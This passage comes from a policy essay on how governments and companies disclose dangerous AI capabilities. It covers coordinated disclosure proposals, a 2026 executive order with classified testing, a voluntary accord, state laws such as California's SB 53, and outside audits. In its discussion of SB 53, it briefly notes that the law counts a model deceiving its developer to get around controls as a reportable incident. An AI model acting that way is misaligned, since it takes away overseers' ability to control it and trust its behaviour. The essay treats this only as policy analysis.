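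O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is roughly 7 to 67 reports per employee, and at the upper end staff would have little time to check each one. Many of the experts thought that current definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies that fear penalties might then report nearly everything, while others might report too little because they doubt that legal protections cover them.

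In one imagined case, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, CISA confirms the result, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws. An adversary builds a similar model a year later but does little damage with it. Part of this later happened with Claude Mythos Preview, except that Anthropic organised the repairs through its own programme and chose the partners. Defenders also had less time, because Moonshot released the weights of a strong hacking model about seven months after Anthropic's announcement.

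### Why a capability is harder to disclose than a flaw

The proposal borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the details become public after the maker has had time to repair it. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, recounts that researchers used to publish flaws immediately, while makers sometimes denied the flaws or treated the researchers as criminals. A coordination centre opened at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Shared rules followed, and later researchers gained legal protection and a market developed in rewards for finding flaws.

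This process works because a flaw, like the weakness in DNA screening, usually has an owner who can fix it. A capability often can't be fixed this way, because safeguards don't remove it and other developers may independently build models with the same capability. If a model can break into a common type of database, the lasting fix is to protect the databases, which thousands of organisations may have to do.

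The secrecy also has no natural end. A researcher can publish a flaw once most users have installed the fix, but defenders may never finish preparing for a general hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues therefore aim to gain time. They write that defenders need attackers to be unaware that the ability is available, or at least unable to get a model that has it. After a general release, usually neither is true unless the model's safeguards hold.

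Ordinary buyers do not receive these reports. CISA might tell a city to update its database without telling it that the model inside its permit assistant was the reason. The system would not cover the ability to compile a list of empty houses, and neither do the EU's rules.

### Which office should receive the reports

Kraprayoon and colleagues would put the coordinator in BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. In 2024 BIS was already receiving reports on advanced models under an executive order from President Biden, and it had experts on AI and computer chips. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so BIS lost the advantage of already receiving those reports.

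BIS restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A developer that reported a capability to BIS would be giving evidence to the office that could stop its sales, and the memo lists targeted export controls among the possible responses. O'Brien and colleagues also consider the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and note that companies might worry less about reporting to it because its parent body is not a regulator. After the June 2026 restrictions, the centre looks like the better choice, but only if BIS could not get the reports from it just by asking.

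### The June order and the secret framework

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on June 2, 2026, ten days before the action against Anthropic. The order directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

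The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. According to an analysis by the consultancy BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

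This arrangement lets officials test the model themselves instead of relying on a report. They can find capabilities that the developer missed or would prefer not to disclose, but the classified tests cover only hacking. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order does not require anyone to inform buyers. The order creates a clearing house for software flaws but not for model capabilities.

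A city could still benefit from the order, which directs CISA to help state and local authorities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The city might therefore receive a powerful model to defend its network without learning anything about the model in its permit assistant.

The White House met the August 1 deadline for its AI framework but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Large companies have read it, but most open-source developers have not, according to Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats were still pressing for answers in October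 (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes judging such a system by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can tell which models it covers. Customers currently cannot. Developers are not much better off, because the order sets no deadline for the government's answer. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers also have little means of challenging a decision that rests on classified evidence.

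### Whether the arrangement amounts to licensing

At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, which amounted to a form of review before the framework was finished. OpenAI showed officials the model's capabilities and told them which partners would get it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

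In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He makes the case more fully in the article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the steps together let the president set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it, though no single step created a licence. He warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access before an election.

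Dean Ball reached a similar conclusion from the political right in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). When Trump signed the order, Ball had predicted that it would become an involuntary approval system.

The administration says the framework is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, and it rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Just Security argued in June that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. But the Commerce Department soon restricted Anthropic's models under existing export law.

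The critics are right that a company has little freedom to refuse if it thinks it could lose its best product by refusing. Still, a licence normally comes with a published standard and a right of appeal, so in those respects the present arrangement protects developers less than licensing would. The evidence also comes mainly from two cases within one month, and other developers may have had a different experience. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, makes the opposite complaint, that the order contains the parts of a workable system but does not make it mandatory. A public law could answer both complaints by requiring testing and limiting what officials may do with the results.

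### The September accord and the state laws

On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made with the president. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, so the accord is not limited to machines that surpass people. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

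Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are final. An audit of controls could establish whether a company follows its own testing procedures, but it would not necessarily report what the tests found. The public accounts of the accord mention no duty to report a new capability and no right for customers to read the audits.

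State laws are binding and deal mostly with incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Most of these incidents involve actual harm, but one exception is close to a capability, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

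SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. A city can read this summary, so it is more useful to buyers than anything in the federal arrangements. But the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers can also remove details from the summary to protect trade secrets or security.

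New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law is similar. It is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

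| Arrangement | What sets off a report or test | Who receives the information | What an ordinary buyer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure (proposed in 2024) | Evidence of a dual-use capability | The coordinator, then agencies and firms that can respond | Nothing by right |
| June 2 executive order | A developer offers a model for testing | Federal agencies | Nothing by right |
| September accord | No known duty to report a capability | Outside auditors | Not yet known |
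| California | An incident; the release of a new model | The state for incidents; the public for the risk summary | The risk summary and the safety framework |
| New York | An incident | The state | The safety framework |
| Illinois | An incident; a yearly audit from 2028 | The state for incidents; the auditor | The safety framework |

These laws might not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about reports of serious incidents. These reports, too, would come after something had gone wrong, whereas Kraprayoon and colleagues want capabilities reported so that defenders can prevent the worst incidents.

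### What an outside audit could tell a buyer

An auditor can examine confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Frontier AI Auditing* for the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use, as was the case at first with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

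The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more unpublished information and take less on trust. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

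Suppose a level 2 audit covers the developer of the model in the permit assistant. The auditor confirms that the developer tested a named version for hacking ability, that the tests were sound, and that the system card reports the results fairly. The city can rely on this much more than on the developer's word. It still cannot conclude that the assistant is unable to list empty houses, because the auditor did not examine the integrator's product or the permit records. Brundage and colleagues also want a finding to lapse automatically when the conditions behind it change, so the city should check that the audit still applies to the version it is buying.

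The city would probably receive a summary or a redacted report, while the developer's board and perhaps a regulator would see the full one. Before relying on the summary, the city should look for the level of assurance, the abilities the auditor tested independently, and some indication of what is missing. It should also find out who paid for the audit, because companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods on staff who move between auditors and developers, and creating a body to oversee the auditors. Several members of this group work for organisations that test AI models and might gain from a rule requiring audits, but the conflict of interest they describe is real.

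They also recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. A single city could not pay for an audit of a large developer, but it could prefer integrators whose developers have been audited.

### The hazards of telling more people

As with the EU's confidential reports, details of a dangerous ability can help attackers. Before release, news of the ability could also prompt someone to steal the model. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep the news within a small group while the developer still controls access, but a much weaker one once the model is on sale.

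The usual compromise is to inform people in stages. Aspen Digital proposes a system of "Responsible Advanced Access", in which organisations whose failure would endanger the public get powerful models early. The rules on who qualifies, what they must do and what happens if they misuse the model would be public, but the technical findings would not. The proposal's four contributors all work for Comcast, a communications company that could expect to qualify. Even so, their argument is sound. No developer knows all the software that hospitals, power companies and telephone networks depend on, so a developer choosing partners alone will miss some organisations that need access.

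Staged access also favors early recipients, who can repair their systems before competitors can. Excluded companies cannot tell whether risk or personal connections decided who got access. A small city would probably be in the last group to hear about a new capability. Public criteria would at least let it see why, and apply for earlier access if it ran something important, such as a water system.

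Developers also worry that reports will help their rivals. O'Brien and colleagues would keep training methods out of the reports and rely on the Freedom of Information Act's existing exemption for trade secrets. That protects the most valuable details, but learning that an ability is achievable can encourage a competitor to pursue it. The harm to the developer is small if it was about to advertise the ability anyway, but larger if it found the ability months before release.

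The most serious risk is that developers and researchers will stop looking for new capabilities. A tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information could face criminal penalties for having it, and confirming that a recipe for an illegal drug works could mean making the drug. When O'Brien and colleagues recommended legal protection for people who report, in 2024, employees of AI companies had no specific whistleblower protection, and many had signed agreements not to speak. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. California's law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

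Such measures protect the person or company that reports, but officials could still restrict sales of the product. O'Brien and colleagues also want penalties for failing to report, but these give companies more reason to avoid testing unless it is compulsory, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model of product risks. A fixed set of required tests would solve this problem for the capabilities it covers, but not for those nobody has thought of.

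A developer would also have less to fear if it knew in advance which findings would lead to a restriction and how to get the restriction lifted. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their tests classified but publish a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether their models are under review. Buyers could use the same threshold to check whether the government considers the model behind a product dangerous enough to examine.
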